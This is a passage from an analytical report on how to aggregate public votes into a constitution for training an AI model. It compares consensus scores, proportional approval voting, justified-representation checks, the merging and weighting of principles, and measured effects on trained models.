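Passes distort this index. If everyone passes on a statement, both shares are zero and the index is 1, the same value as for a sharply disputed statement. The team therefore also calculated an adjusted version, which multiplies the index by the share of votes that are not passes, so a statement that everyone passes on scores 0. The median of the adjusted index was 0.23, so passes made little difference overall.

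The index is unsuitable for selecting principles, because a statement that 95 per cent of people reject scores as well as one that 95 per cent accept. It also does not account for groups. Suppose a tenth of the participants form one group and all reject a statement that everyone else supports. The index is 0.2, which makes the statement less polarised than the median statement of 2023, but its group-aware consensus is zero before smoothing.

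Huang and colleagues took the low values as a sign that subgroups were unlikely to reject the resulting principles as unrepresentative of their views. The median alone cannot support that conclusion, because it does not show whether the same people dissent each time. If one voter in eight dissents from a typical statement and the dissenters vary, nearly everyone supports most of the constitution. If the dissenters are largely the same people, they would find little in it that they had voted for.

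## Choosing between common ground and proportional representation

A convener can fill a constitution with rules that nearly everyone accepts, or give each sizeable viewpoint a share of the rules. These aims conflict when the same people keep dissenting, because any rule included to represent them takes the place of one with wider support. Choosing between the aims is a value judgment, so collecting more votes or improving the software cannot settle it.

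### What the consensus score left out in 2023

The 2023 list left out both the seed statement that put the common good first and the opposing one that put individual liberty first. Yet under principle 45 of the public constitution, the model should prefer the response that "most encourages the common good between humans", inspires peaceful dialogue and helps communities flourish. Huang and colleagues created this principle by merging three participants' statements, none of which mentioned a trade-off. Principle 75 similarly calls for respect for human autonomy without specifying what should give way to it.

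The constitution therefore endorses both values but does not rank them. If a user asks whether a town should be able to take a farmer's land for a flood barrier, one principle favours the town and the other favours the farmer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, and that settling them "will need much more human input and care". Dropping the two seeds left the model to take sides based on the rest of its training, on which the public did not vote.

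However, the votes do not reveal two clear camps. The two seed statements had 59 and 57 per cent agreement, so at least 16 per cent of people must agree with both. Sampling noise on that figure is about 9 points either way, so the overlap is probably real if the people who saw each statement were typical of the sample. Some participants presumably liked both statements when they saw each one alone. To learn how people would settle the conflict, a convener should show them both statements together and ask them to choose.

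### Statements as candidates for a committee

Selecting statements resembles electing a committee, so *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, by Halpern and colleagues, applies fairness standards from research on elections. It starts from a problem with choosing the most approved statements. If 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, every statement chosen comes from the first set. Polis tries to avoid this by using opinion groups, but its method does not guarantee a representative result.

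Justified representation is a guarantee of this kind. With n participants and k places, a group deserves a place if it has at least n/k members who all approve of the same statement. A list provides justified representation if every such group has at least one member who approves of something on it. For 100 participants and four places, n/k is 25. The 49 people in the minority qualify because they exceed that number and agree with one another, but none of them approves of anything on the majority's list, so that list does not provide justified representation.

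Proportional approval voting meets this standard. Each participant contributes one point for the first selected statement they approve, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The rule selects the list with the highest average score. A statement therefore adds more to the score if its supporters approve few other statements on the list.

Suppose 51 people approve four statements and the other 49 approve four different ones. The table gives the score for each way of dividing four places.

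| Places for the 51 | Places for the 49 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.063 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.425 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.408 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.021 |

In the second row, each of the 51 contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83 points, and each of the 49 contributes one point. The total is 142.5, an average of 1.425. An even split scores highest, so proportional approval voting gives each side two places.

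The rule also satisfies a stricter standard, extended justified representation. If a group has at least ℓ × n/k members who agree on at least ℓ statements, one of its members must approve at least ℓ of the selected statements. Here two places require 50 people, so the group of 51 deserves two and the group of 49 only one. Giving the majority three of the four places therefore meets this standard too, even though it has only two more people than the minority. A convener who chooses proportional representation must still decide how exact the proportions should be.

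Finding the list with the highest score can take too long when there are many statements. Analysts can instead start from any list and keep swapping statements until no swap raises the score by more than a small amount. The resulting list still satisfies both guarantees.

### Why a long, popular list passes easily

If the pool in the example also contained four statements that all 100 people approve, proportional approval voting would select those four, with a score of 2.083. The rule gives factions separate places only when too few statements have everyone's approval.

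Halpern and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested their methods on Polis conversations. Most of the conversations contained several statements that nearly everyone approved, which made the standards trivial to satisfy. The researchers therefore removed every statement with more than 60 per cent approval. In the 2023 exercise, where the median statement had about 84 per cent agreement, the same filter would have removed most of the statements.

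With 1,002 participants and 75 places, any 14 people who agree on a statement are a large enough group to deserve a place. The public constitution fails such a group only if none of its members approves of any of the constitution's principles, including those in favour of honesty and against cruelty. The constitution therefore almost certainly provides justified representation, even though it leaves out both sides of the dispute over the common good.

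Proportional approval voting might not have restored either side. A participant who already approves 60 statements on the list adds 1/61 of a point for another one, while a participant who approves only 30 adds 1/31, about twice as much. A statement with 59 per cent support could displace one with 85 per cent only if its supporters had far fewer approved statements on the list than other participants. The rule gives people a fair number of statements they agree with, but it does not ensure that the list covers subjects on which they disagree with each other. A convener who wants to include contested subjects should reserve some places for them, or set the near-universal statements aside before applying the rule.

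### Finding a proportional list when most votes are missing

Once participants are in groups, a consensus score can be calculated from the votes on each statement separately, but a proportional rule also requires data on which statements the same people approve.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which two of three statements must be chosen. Half the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. Each statement has 50 per cent approval, so the totals give no reason to prefer one over another. But a list of statements 2 and 3 contains nothing that the first half approve, while either list that includes statement 1 contains something that each participant approves. Only people who vote on at least two of the three statements can reveal this pattern. If the participants of 2023 had each cast 38 votes, spread evenly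 over the 275 statements, about 19 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair, and only two or three on all the statements in any given set of three.

For longer lists, opinions can form patterns that do not appear even in the votes on every pair of statements. This makes it impractical to use a fixed plan, which decides before voting starts which statements each person will see. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some list lengths, the number of voters such a plan needs to achieve justified representation grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then multiply the number of voters needed by about 2,000. This result applies to the worst case, in which opinions form a pattern that is very hard to detect, but a convener with a fixed plan cannot rule that case out.

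An adaptive plan uses earlier votes to decide what later participants see. Halpern and colleagues propose a method that starts with a provisional list of statements. It shows each new participant the whole list and a few other statements, then estimates how much each of the other statements would add to the list's score under proportional approval voting. It adds the best one, removes the statement that contributes least, and continues with new participants. Because everyone votes on the whole provisional list, the votes show which statements the same people approve, so the method doesn't need to test every combination.

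For a list of a given length, the number of voters that an adaptive plan needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. But the proven bound is still about six billion voters for a list of five statements chosen from 275, with 20 votes per person and 95 per cent confidence. That many would be enough for any pattern of opinion, and real conversations should need far fewer.

To find out how many are enough in practice, the researchers simulated the method on 13 Polis conversations, with between 87 and 1,000 voters and lists of five, seven or ten statements. They filled in missing votes with predictions so that the simulation could ask anyone about any statement. Each simulated voter answered 20 questions. The researchers then checked whether each list met a condition that guarantees extended justified representation. An improved version of the method, which reuses old votes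 and shows promising statements more often, failed to meet the condition in 17 per cent of cases. The basic version failed in 66 per cent. Picking the most approved statements failed in 38 per cent, even with access to every vote. A list that fails to meet the condition may still be representative, so these figures overstate the failures of all three methods.

In a test on Reddit data, fewer voters approved of almost none of the chosen comments under proportional selection, but fewer also approved of most of them. The researchers combined votes from a general politics forum and a conservative one, then selected ten comments in two ways. When they took the ten most approved comments, about 60 per cent of voters approved of at least seven, but about a quarter approved of one or none. When they used an approximation of proportional approval voting, only about 40 per cent approved of at least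 seven, but fewer than 10 per cent approved of one or none.

The adaptive method does not suit a full constitution, because each participant has to vote on every statement on the provisional list and at least one more. A 75-statement constitution would require at least 76 votes from each participant, twice the average in 2023. The method would suit a list of perhaps ten contested principles. The convener would also need to control which statements each participant sees and set a deadline for new statements, since late submissions may not collect enough votes for the guarantee to cover them.

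### Balancing the size of each viewpoint

Justified representation can give a misleading picture of opinion. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) imagine nine people who share an opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each opinion satisfies justified representation because everyone approves of something on it, but a reader would think the group was evenly divided.

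Balanced justified representation prevents this by matching every participant to one statement on the list. With n participants and k statements, each statement must have n/k participants, rounded up or down. The list fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their own match below that level. If ten statements represent the ten people in the example, nine must express the majority's opinion.

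*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) develops this standard for a process in which a language model writes the statements. If five statements are to represent 100 participants, each has to represent 20 people. The model writes the statement that would get the highest rating from the least enthusiastic of its 20 strongest supporters. The process matches those 20 people to the statement, then repeats the step with the people who remain until everyone has a match.

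To prove that this works, suppose that 20 people would all rate a certain statement "excellent". Until the process matches one of them, all 20 are still available, so the model could write that statement. If it writes a different one, that one must do at least as well, which means that all 20 people matched to it rate it "excellent" or better. The first member of the group to be matched therefore gets a statement they rate "excellent" or better, so the group is not ignored.

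The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not only those that participants submitted. It assumes that the model can write the best possible statement and predict perfectly how each person would rate it. Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker version for imperfect models, which covers only larger groups with clearer grievances as the model's errors grow. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the process as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. This may be true of methods that write new statements, but proportional approval voting also has proven guarantees when the statements come from participants.

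In the pilot, 84 of 100 new participants said that their matched statement captured their view of abortion policy at least "excellently". But a statement in this process serves a different purpose from a principle in a constitution. Fish and colleagues treat each statement as an entire viewpoint, and think each person should have one statement that represents them very well instead of several that they mildly agree with. They rejected the alternative because it would produce lists of "vague, inoffensive statements", which reveal little about what people think.

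By that standard, much of the 2023 constitution represents nobody very well. Its principles include preferring the "most friendly" response and the "most acceptable" one. If participants only voted to agree or disagree, it would probably pass the balanced test too, because nearly everyone could be matched with a principle they approve of. The test is hard to pass only when participants report how fully a statement expresses their view. A convener who cares about this kind of representation therefore has to collect ratings, or written opinions from which to predict them.

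### Comparing the rules on real opinions

In their study of Americans' opinions on protests, Hafid and colleagues compared more rules than the two discussed earlier. They measured five things:

- the share of participants who approve of nothing on the list;
- the same share within political groups, taking the median group;
- consensus, which is the highest agreement that any selected statement has in the group that likes it least;
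- coverage, or how closely some selected statement resembles even the most unusual opinion in the pool;
- redundancy, the share of selected statements that repeat another one.

No rule did best on everything, as the table shows for the more divisive questions.

| Rule | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | Consensus similar to that of the representation rules | Left many people with nothing; usually the worst coverage |
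| Minimum rule across five political leanings | Highest consensus; left fewer people with nothing than the most approvals did | Usually behind the representation rules on that measure; needs data on political views |
| Widest coverage | Best coverage, least redundancy, few people left out on medium-length lists | No guarantee for sizeable groups |
| Justified representation, ordinary or balanced | Left the fewest people with nothing on very short lists | Lower consensus than the minimum rule |

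The representation rules had their clearest advantage when the list had only two or three places. In a short list, one redundant statement can leave a group unrepresented, while a longer list will usually include something for most people even without a proportional rule. These results support using proportional rules more for a summary of a few statements than for a constitution of 75 principles.

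Hafid and colleagues also tested their own rule, which adds a preference for varied statements to the balanced version. They report that it offers the best compromise on short lists. But their definition of similarity, as printed, treats two opinions as near-duplicates unless more than 80 per cent of participants voted differently on them. That would make almost every pair near-duplicates, so the results for the established rules are safer to rely on.

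The researchers repeated the comparison on a virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, where people had voted on every opinion in their small group, so no predictions were needed. The main pattern held, although each group had only five people and five opinions, and the researchers could not test the minimum rule because the data lacked political affiliations. They were surprised that picking the most approved opinion worked best when there was only one place. This follows from the measure, because the most approved opinion leaves the fewest people without an opinion they approve. The representation rules instead look for an opinion that n/k participants all approve. With one place, n/k is everyone, and if no opinion is unanimous, the rules as programmed pick one at random.

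These comparisons all use votes that people cast for another purpose, and most of the American votes are predictions that the researchers rounded to approval or disapproval. The comparisons cannot show whether participants would notice the difference between two lists.

*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) reports a randomised controlled trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used a nationally representative sample to compare three ways of summarising an online discussion. The first was Polis's own summary, which uses opinion groups. The second used an algorithm inspired by social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and aimed to portray all perspectives. The third drew on argumentation theory and tried to avoid placing opposing comments within the same perspective. Participants judged how well the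 summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's.

Random assignment makes this the best evidence that proportional selection can make people feel better represented. However, a summary for policymakers can report opposing views side by side without anyone having to act on both. Someone who is glad to find their opinion in such a summary may still object to a chatbot whose rules include their opponents' opinion as well as their own.

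### Checking whether a list ignores anyone

A convener can check any finished list for justified representation, whichever rule produced it. For each omitted statement, the convener counts the people who approve of it but of nothing on the list. With n participants and k statements on the list, the list fails if any count reaches n/k, because a group that large deserves a statement it approves of. The check requires each person's vote on every statement on the list, so the convener must collect or predict those votes.

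In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) extended the check to degrees of preference and applied it to 12 sessions in which moderators had chosen a few of the participants' questions for a panel of experts. The moderators' choices failed this check in half the sessions. The largest failure was in Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, where about 60 of the 293 people in the data would have preferred the same omitted question to any of the 11 that the moderator chose. That is more than twice the 27 people needed for a question to deserve a place.

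De and colleagues assumed that people prefer questions whose text resembles their own, and measured the resemblance with a language model. They did not ask participants what they thought of the questions. A selection that fails their audit therefore suggests that the moderator overlooked a common concern, but it does not prove that participants felt ignored. The moderators may also have had other aims, such as choosing questions that the experts could answer well. Still, the audit takes little effort, and a convener who selects principles by hand could use it to find groups to consult.

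### The case for common ground

A constitution has to direct one model, but a proportional list may contradict itself. If developers trained a model on both of the rejected seeds, drawing one at random for each comparison would favour the common good in some cases and individual liberty in others. The preference model might then learn that neither answer is better, and small accidents in the rest of the training could determine what the chatbot does.

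An and Du describe constitutional training as a form of judgment aggregation, the problem of combining people's opinions on connected statements into a consistent whole. Suppose that participants form three equal groups and vote on these statements:

- The AI should answer adults' questions about drug doses.
- The AI should treat teenagers exactly as it treats adults.
- The AI should not answer teenagers' questions about drug doses.

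One group accepts the first and second statements, another accepts the first and third, and the remaining group accepts the second and third. Each group's view is consistent, and each statement has two-thirds support, but an AI could not follow all three statements at once.

A high cut-off reduces this danger. If all participants have consistent views, each must reject at least one statement in a contradictory set, so at least one statement can have no more than two-thirds support in a set of three, or 80 per cent in a set of five. Statements needed about 82 per cent agreement overall to qualify in 2023, so on that assumption no set of five or fewer qualifying statements could be contradictory. Proportional selection lacks this protection because it can admit a statement that most people reject.

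But the protection is incomplete. The overlap between supporters of the common good and supporters of individual liberty suggests that some participants held inconsistent views or saw no contradiction. Principles can also conflict in a particular conversation without contradicting each other in general. Under one principle in the public constitution, the model should go along with a user's questions "without filter", and under another, it should not choose responses that give advice on unlawful acts. Both passed the consensus test, but they conflict when a user asks how to pick a lock.

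### Dividing the work between the two aims

Common ground is the better basis for rules that apply to every user, since people who dislike such a rule cannot opt out. It works less well for handling disputes, because the model will sometimes have to answer a question that the common-ground list doesn't settle. The convener can handle disputes separately by drawing up a short proportional list of the main positions and deciding what the model should do about each disagreement.

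For some disputes, the model can describe the positions and let the user judge. For others, such as how blunt the model should be, each user could choose a setting, because the choice mainly affects that user. Neither solution works when participants disagree about whether the model should help someone do something that may harm others. The convener then needs a decision, and should ask participants to choose between specific alternatives instead of voting on each one separately.

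Participants can also judge the finished lists. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people compared constitutions produced by two different methods. They showed little preference between individual principles, but when they compared whole constitutions, they preferred those from one of the methods on every criterion. The paper attributes this to how the principles work together, although many small differences could also add up to a noticeable one. Either way, votes on separate statements may miss something people care about. A convener who cannot decide between common ground and proportional representation could draw up a list of each kind from the same votes and ask a new sample of people which one they would rather have a chatbot follow.

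## Turning the selected statements into training principles

The 2023 participants voted on sentences about what an AI should or should not do. Before training, Huang and colleagues merged similar sentences and reworded them as instructions, so nobody had voted on the principles in their final form.

### Merging similar statements

The paper's appendix shows how the team combined statements under 16 themes. Counting its entries gives about 71 statements combined into 34 principles. Each of the other 41 principles seems to come from a single statement, which would mean about 112 statements passed the cut-off. The count is approximate because the appendix misprints the statements on diversity and apparently omits one on honesty.

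Some merges made little difference. The team combined a statement that the AI should be easy to understand with one that it should give clear and concise answers, and the resulting principle covers both. Other merges changed what participants had approved. The team merged "The AI should be fair" into a principle about being fair and impartial, although some people think fairness can require favouring those who are worse off. "AI should only be used as a tool for good" limits how people may use AI, but it became part of a principle about which reply contributes most to the good of humans.

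A merged principle also has no agreement score of its own. If 85 per cent of people agree with each of two statements, as few as 70 per cent may agree with both, and with three statements the figure could be as low as 55 per cent. The true figures are probably higher, because people who agree with one statement on a theme tend to agree with similar ones, but only a second vote on the merged wording would confirm this.

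Merging can create a conflict within a principle. Principle 39 favours the response that is "most kind, honest, objective, and helpful". It combines three statements, one of which was only about kindness. When a user wants an opinion on a weak business plan, the kinder reply may not be the more honest one, and the principle gives no way to choose between them.

### How merging sets the weight of an idea

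The team merged statements so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several people had proposed it. The concern was reasonable because Bai and colleagues' method draws principles at random, so an idea that takes up a tenth of the list is drawn about a tenth of the time.

The appendix lists twelve statements on reliability, factual accuracy and honesty, which became eight of the 75 principles, or about 11 per cent. If the team had merged those eight into one, the list would have had 68 principles, and honesty would have accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the draws. Over the 182,831 comparisons that Bai and colleagues used, an honesty principle would be drawn about 19,500 times with the actual list and 2,700 times with the shorter one. The first stage of their training revised each reply four times, with a new draw each time. At least one honesty principle would guide the revisions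 for 36 per cent of prompts with the actual list, but for only 6 per cent with the shorter one.

The next table compares each theme's share of the final list with the share it would have had if the team had turned all 112 statements into separate principles.

| Theme | Statements | Principles | Share without merging | Share after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, accuracy and honesty | 12 | 8 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
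| Objectivity and lack of bias | 10 | 4 | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Human control over AI | 9 | 5 | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Avoiding harm | 6 | 3 | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Benefiting humans | 6 | 2 | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Accessibility for disabled people | 3 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Any statement left unmerged | 1 | 1 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Merging statements left honesty's share unchanged and cut objectivity's by 40%. The weight of each statement the team did not merge, presumably including the one behind "least scary", rose by 50%. The team can defend keeping eight principles on honesty, since admitting to flaws is a different idea from avoiding misinformation. But another team could have defended three or four, and the participants never voted on how many principles to divide a theme into.

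Some near-duplicates also remained. Principles 8 and 15 are both about respect, 58 and 67 about boundaries, and 43 and 44 about misinformation. Adding the other principles that mention honesty, misinformation or deception raises honesty's share to 12 of 75, or 16 per cent.

An idea's share of the draws is only a rough guide to its influence. The model learns from a draw only if the principle favours one of the two replies. The prompts came from attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the principle on accessibility would often have been irrelevant. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public constitution might have worked better. Some training data also came from outside the constitution. Bai and colleagues used another 135,296 comparisons from people judging helpfulness, which would reduce honesty's share of all comparisons to about 6 per cent.

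Counting principles may be even less informative for newer training methods. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gets its reward from a language model that checks each answer against the constitution, apparently without first picking out one principle. That model might not give honesty more weight because it appears in eight places. However, the paper also generates training questions that each involve one of the constitution's rules, so rules with more questions could still get more weight.

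A convener who uses random draws can control each theme's weight by first drawing a theme and then a principle within it. Someone must still choose those weights. Huang and colleagues recognised that some principles probably matter more to people than others. To set the weights, a convener could ask participants to divide 100 points among the themes.

### From statements to instructions

The statement "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Two replies can both meet the original standard, but the instruction still requires a choice between them, so it can reward ever more respect. Suppose two replies politely correct a user's mistake, but one first praises the question at length. A participant who wanted a respectful AI might see no reason to prefer either, while a model following the instruction might choose the one with the praise. Over thousands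 of comparisons, this could teach the assistant to flatter people.

Bai and colleagues' method reduces the danger by recording the probability that the evaluating model assigns to each reply, rather than only which one it chooses. Two almost equally respectful replies therefore get a label close to 50:50. A small but consistent preference can still add up over many comparisons. In their experiments, models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

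Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Anthropic's constitution contains several such limits, including a warning against replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive". The public constitution has fewer, because participants did not propose them and the team changed participants' wording as little as possible. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the model trained on the public constitution sometimes sounded less polite. A convener may therefore have to choose between wording that participants would recognise and wording that trains a better assistant.

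Rewording can also change a statement's content. "The AI should never provide misinformation" became an instruction to choose the response "least intended to provide misinformation", which no longer covers honest mistakes. Another participant thought the AI should "perhaps" warn people against relying on it alone. That statement helped produce a principle that drops the "perhaps" and favours whichever response most encourages the user to look elsewhere.

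Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested how the phrasing of principles affects a model's choices. They took 185 principles from several sources, including the 2023 exercise, and had a small language model use each one to choose between replies in 1,800 conversations. They then compared its choices with people's. The odds of a match were 27 per cent higher for principles that describe what a reply should be, such as "most reliable", than for principles that describe what it should avoid. This modest effect would raise a match rate of 55 per cent to about 61.

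The pattern reversed after a model was trained on Anthropic's constitution. A judge compared the model's replies with those it gave before this training, and preferred the new replies 63 per cent of the time under a principle against aggression but only 25 per cent of the time under one about putting humanity first. More than half of the public constitution's principles are phrased positively, which may make them harder to train into a model. But the negative principles that worked well were also more specific, and that may matter more than the phrasing.

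### Conflicts between principles

The evaluating model applies a single principle to each comparison, so the principles are weighed against each other only later, when the preference model learns one score from all the comparisons. If this step works like the Borda count that An and Du describe, the principles take the place of the voters.

The way a team merges statements can therefore decide a conflict between principles. Suppose that all 75 principles apply to a pair of replies. The eight on honesty and 32 others favour reply A, while the other 35 favour reply B, so A wins by 40 to 35. If the team had merged the honesty principles into one, B would win by 35 to 33. The participants' votes and the selected statements would be the same in both cases.

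The sample answers that Huang and colleagues published suggest what can happen when a model has to settle such conflicts itself. The public constitution calls for accuracy, but also for balance that reflects all sides of a situation. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on this constitution answered no and described the evidence. Asked whether climate change is real, it replied that it did not make judgments about this, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real and caused by humans. These are only single answers, but nothing in the constitution explains why one question should get a direct answer and the other should not.

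A priority rule could settle such cases, for example by requiring balance only where informed people disagree. The convener would need to ask participants about the rule, because it would put one statement above another when they had approved each separately.

### The same principles, combined in different ways

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much it matters how principles are combined into a decision. They used language models to infer principles that might explain people's choices between two replies in three datasets. For each pair of replies, a model recorded whether each principle favoured the first, favoured the second or did not apply.

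The researchers then kept the principles fixed and varied the method of using them to choose a reply. In one method, a language model read the whole list and chose. Another method selected the reply that satisfied more of the principles. A priority rule used whichever applicable principle had been most accurate on earlier data, and a decision tree applied a series of yes-or-no tests. The researchers then discarded weak principles, rewrote others using examples where they had failed, and repeated the comparison.

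| Measure on new data | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and majority vote choose the same reply | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Language model and priority rule choose the same reply | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Language model and decision tree choose the same reply | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Language model chooses the reply that people preferred | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote chooses the reply that people preferred | 60.7% | 64.6% |

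With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs. Two methods choosing at random would disagree on half, so the principles left much undecided. Refining the principles reduced the disagreement to just over a fifth. It also nearly closed the accuracy gap between the two methods, which suggests that the language model had been relying on its own preferences where the principles were vague or missing.

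The choice of model also mattered. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 73 per cent of the time. A single model gave the same answer on repeated runs about 81 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement between models was therefore noise, but some came from different interpretations of the same words.

These percentages do not carry over directly to a public constitution. Clifford and colleagues inferred their principles from existing choices and did not train a model on those principles. The public list might do better, since people wrote it to guide behaviour, or worse, since it does not define what makes a response "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable".

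A convener can run the same test on a new list before paying for training. The test requires a few hundred pairs of replies, two language models and at least two ways of combining the principles. The pairs where the results differ show which principles need clearer wording or an order of priority.

### What the public constitution changed in 2023

Huang and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their constitutions. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of correct answers, and the other two give ratings based on people's choices between the models' replies.

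| Test | Trained on the public constitution | Trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Rating labelled "harmfulness" | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The paper labels the rating in the last row inconsistently. It is "harmfulness" in the table, which would make the model trained on the public list the less harmful one, but "harmlessness" in the text, which would reverse the result. Either way, the gap is small, because a 22-point difference on this scale corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

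The clearest difference was that the public model showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories. The gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. All nine results come from the same two models, so a single accident of training could affect them all. Even if the constitutions made no difference, one model could therefore win all nine categories more often than the roughly 1 time in 256 expected if the categories were independent. The researchers report only one model per constitution, so they cannot show how much two models trained on the same list would differ.

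On questions from US opinion surveys, the model trained on the public constitution gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to keep out of politics even though they have political views.

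The two constitutions shared only about half their concepts and also differed in length, repetition and phrasing, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference in stereotyping.

### How much later models respond to a different constitution

Unlike the 2023 team, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured how well models follow single principles. They trained one small model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on only 15 of them. To choose the 15, they identified which principles tended to lead to the same choices, then removed redundant ones and kept those that consistently belonged to a cluster. The model trained on 15 principles was better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training (68 per cent against 58) and about as good at refusing misuse (69 against 70). The two models' scores for general knowledge and arithmetic were within a percentage point of each other.

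Bai and colleagues had similarly found that the number of principles did not significantly affect how harmless the revised replies were. Adding or removing one borderline principle is therefore unlikely to change a model's general safety scores.

However, general safety scores may not capture what a principle does. Across all 58 principles, the judge chose the replies of Kyrychenko and colleagues' trained models over the original model's only about 46 per cent of the time. Training had made the models safer, but their replies did not fit the principles better on average. The judge was a small language model, so a stronger one might have detected more improvement.

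Constitutions with sharply different content have clearer effects. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four. Three followed major ethical theories, which judge actions by their consequences, by moral duties or by the virtues they express, and the fourth told the AI to defer to humans. For each constitution, the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on replies that another model had revised under that constitution. All four copies became much safer than the original, which had given unsafe replies to more than 90 per cent of test prompts. The copy trained on virtues was the safest, and the one trained on deference was the least safe.

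The researchers also tested whether the models agreed with 360 statements of various ethical beliefs. Training on consequences made a model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and training on duties had the opposite effect. The results for the model trained on deference were less clear, partly because it often hedged. Even 500 safety examples on a single subject, such as harassment, shifted most of the models' ethical views as expected. So a list's content can affect answers to questions very different from the training examples. But these constitutions differed from each other much more than two lists drawn from the same votes usually would.

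A principle's effect also depends on how the model already behaves. *MedConstBench* (2026) compares ten models' answers to medical ethics questions under four constitutions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed the most, while scores for acting in the patient's interest, which were already near the maximum, barely moved. If this holds more widely, a consensus rule will tend to select principles that make little difference, such as avoiding cruelty and falsehood, because developers already train models to follow them. The contested principles it leaves out might change a model's behaviour more.

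### Training on lists made from the same votes

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* comes closest to testing the effect of aggregation on a trained model. It used 57,750 comparisons of chatbot replies, made by 1,394 people who were not representative of the United States, to train three models. Training for the first model weighted all the comparisons equally. For the second, it gave more weight to people whom a lottery would often pick for a demographically balanced panel. For the third, it used only the comparisons made by the 145 members of one such panel, drawn by lottery. A language model then judged which of the trained models' replies better fitted the 75 public principles.

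The weighted model beat the unweighted model 52 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the panel beat the unweighted model 62 per cent of the time. The first result is the cleaner test because the two models differed only in how they weighted the same comparisons. The second is harder to interpret. The researchers prove that weighting has the same training objective as averaging over every panel the lottery could draw, so the two methods should have performed similarly if demographic balance were the whole explanation. The larger gain may come partly from the particular panel they drew, or from repeated training on a much smaller set of comparisons.

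Merging the statements also determined how much weight each topic has in the test. Each principle has 40 questions, so the eight principles on honesty account for 320 of the 3,000 questions. Merging the same statements differently could have changed the margins between the models.

This experiment varied whose judgments counted but kept the selection of principles the same. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees, and recommends using the theory of committee elections to design and evaluate ways of choosing a constitution. But no published experiment appears to have trained models on lists made from the same votes by different aggregation rules.

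Such an experiment would need lists of equal length, with the same people merging and rewording the statements on each list under the same instructions. The researchers would then train several models on each list, using different random seeds. If models trained on different lists differ no more than models trained on the same list, the researchers will have found no effect of the rule on behaviour. Most test prompts should concern principles that appear on only one list, since general benchmarks could easily miss the difference.

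## Testing how far the result depends on the procedure

A convener can check whether different procedures produce different lists without the expense of training models on each one. Researchers in psychology and other sciences do something similar through multiverse analysis, in which they list every defensible way of analysing a dataset, run them all and report how the results vary. *Multicurious*, a guide to the technique (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), explains that a single analysis is not enough because teams working independently on the same data often make different reasonable choices and so reach different results without anyone making an error.

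### A test protocol

For a public constitution, the main result of such a test is each statement's inclusion frequency, the share of defensible procedures that select it. A convener can calculate it in six steps:

1. Before voting opens, list the choices in the procedure and the defensible options for each, with a reason for every option. An option belongs on the list if the convener would be willing to defend it as the only method used.
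2. Remove combinations that make no sense or that duplicate another combination.
3. Run every remaining combination on the cleaned votes, and calculate the opinion groups from scratch, since the groups that Polis reports can depend on the order of the votes.
4. Resample the participants. Draw as many people as took part, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep each person's votes together, repeat the grouping, scoring and selection, and do this several hundred times.
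5. Remove each seed statement in turn, then all of them at once, and run the analysis again.
6. Publish each statement's inclusion frequency and the full list that each procedure selects. Report the results of resampling separately.

The number of combinations grows quickly. A convener who considers two ways of treating passes, three ways of smoothing, four ways of grouping participants, three scores and two list lengths would have 144 combinations. But one of the scores, overall agreement, does not use groups, so its 48 combinations contain only 12 different procedures, which leaves 108 different procedures in total.

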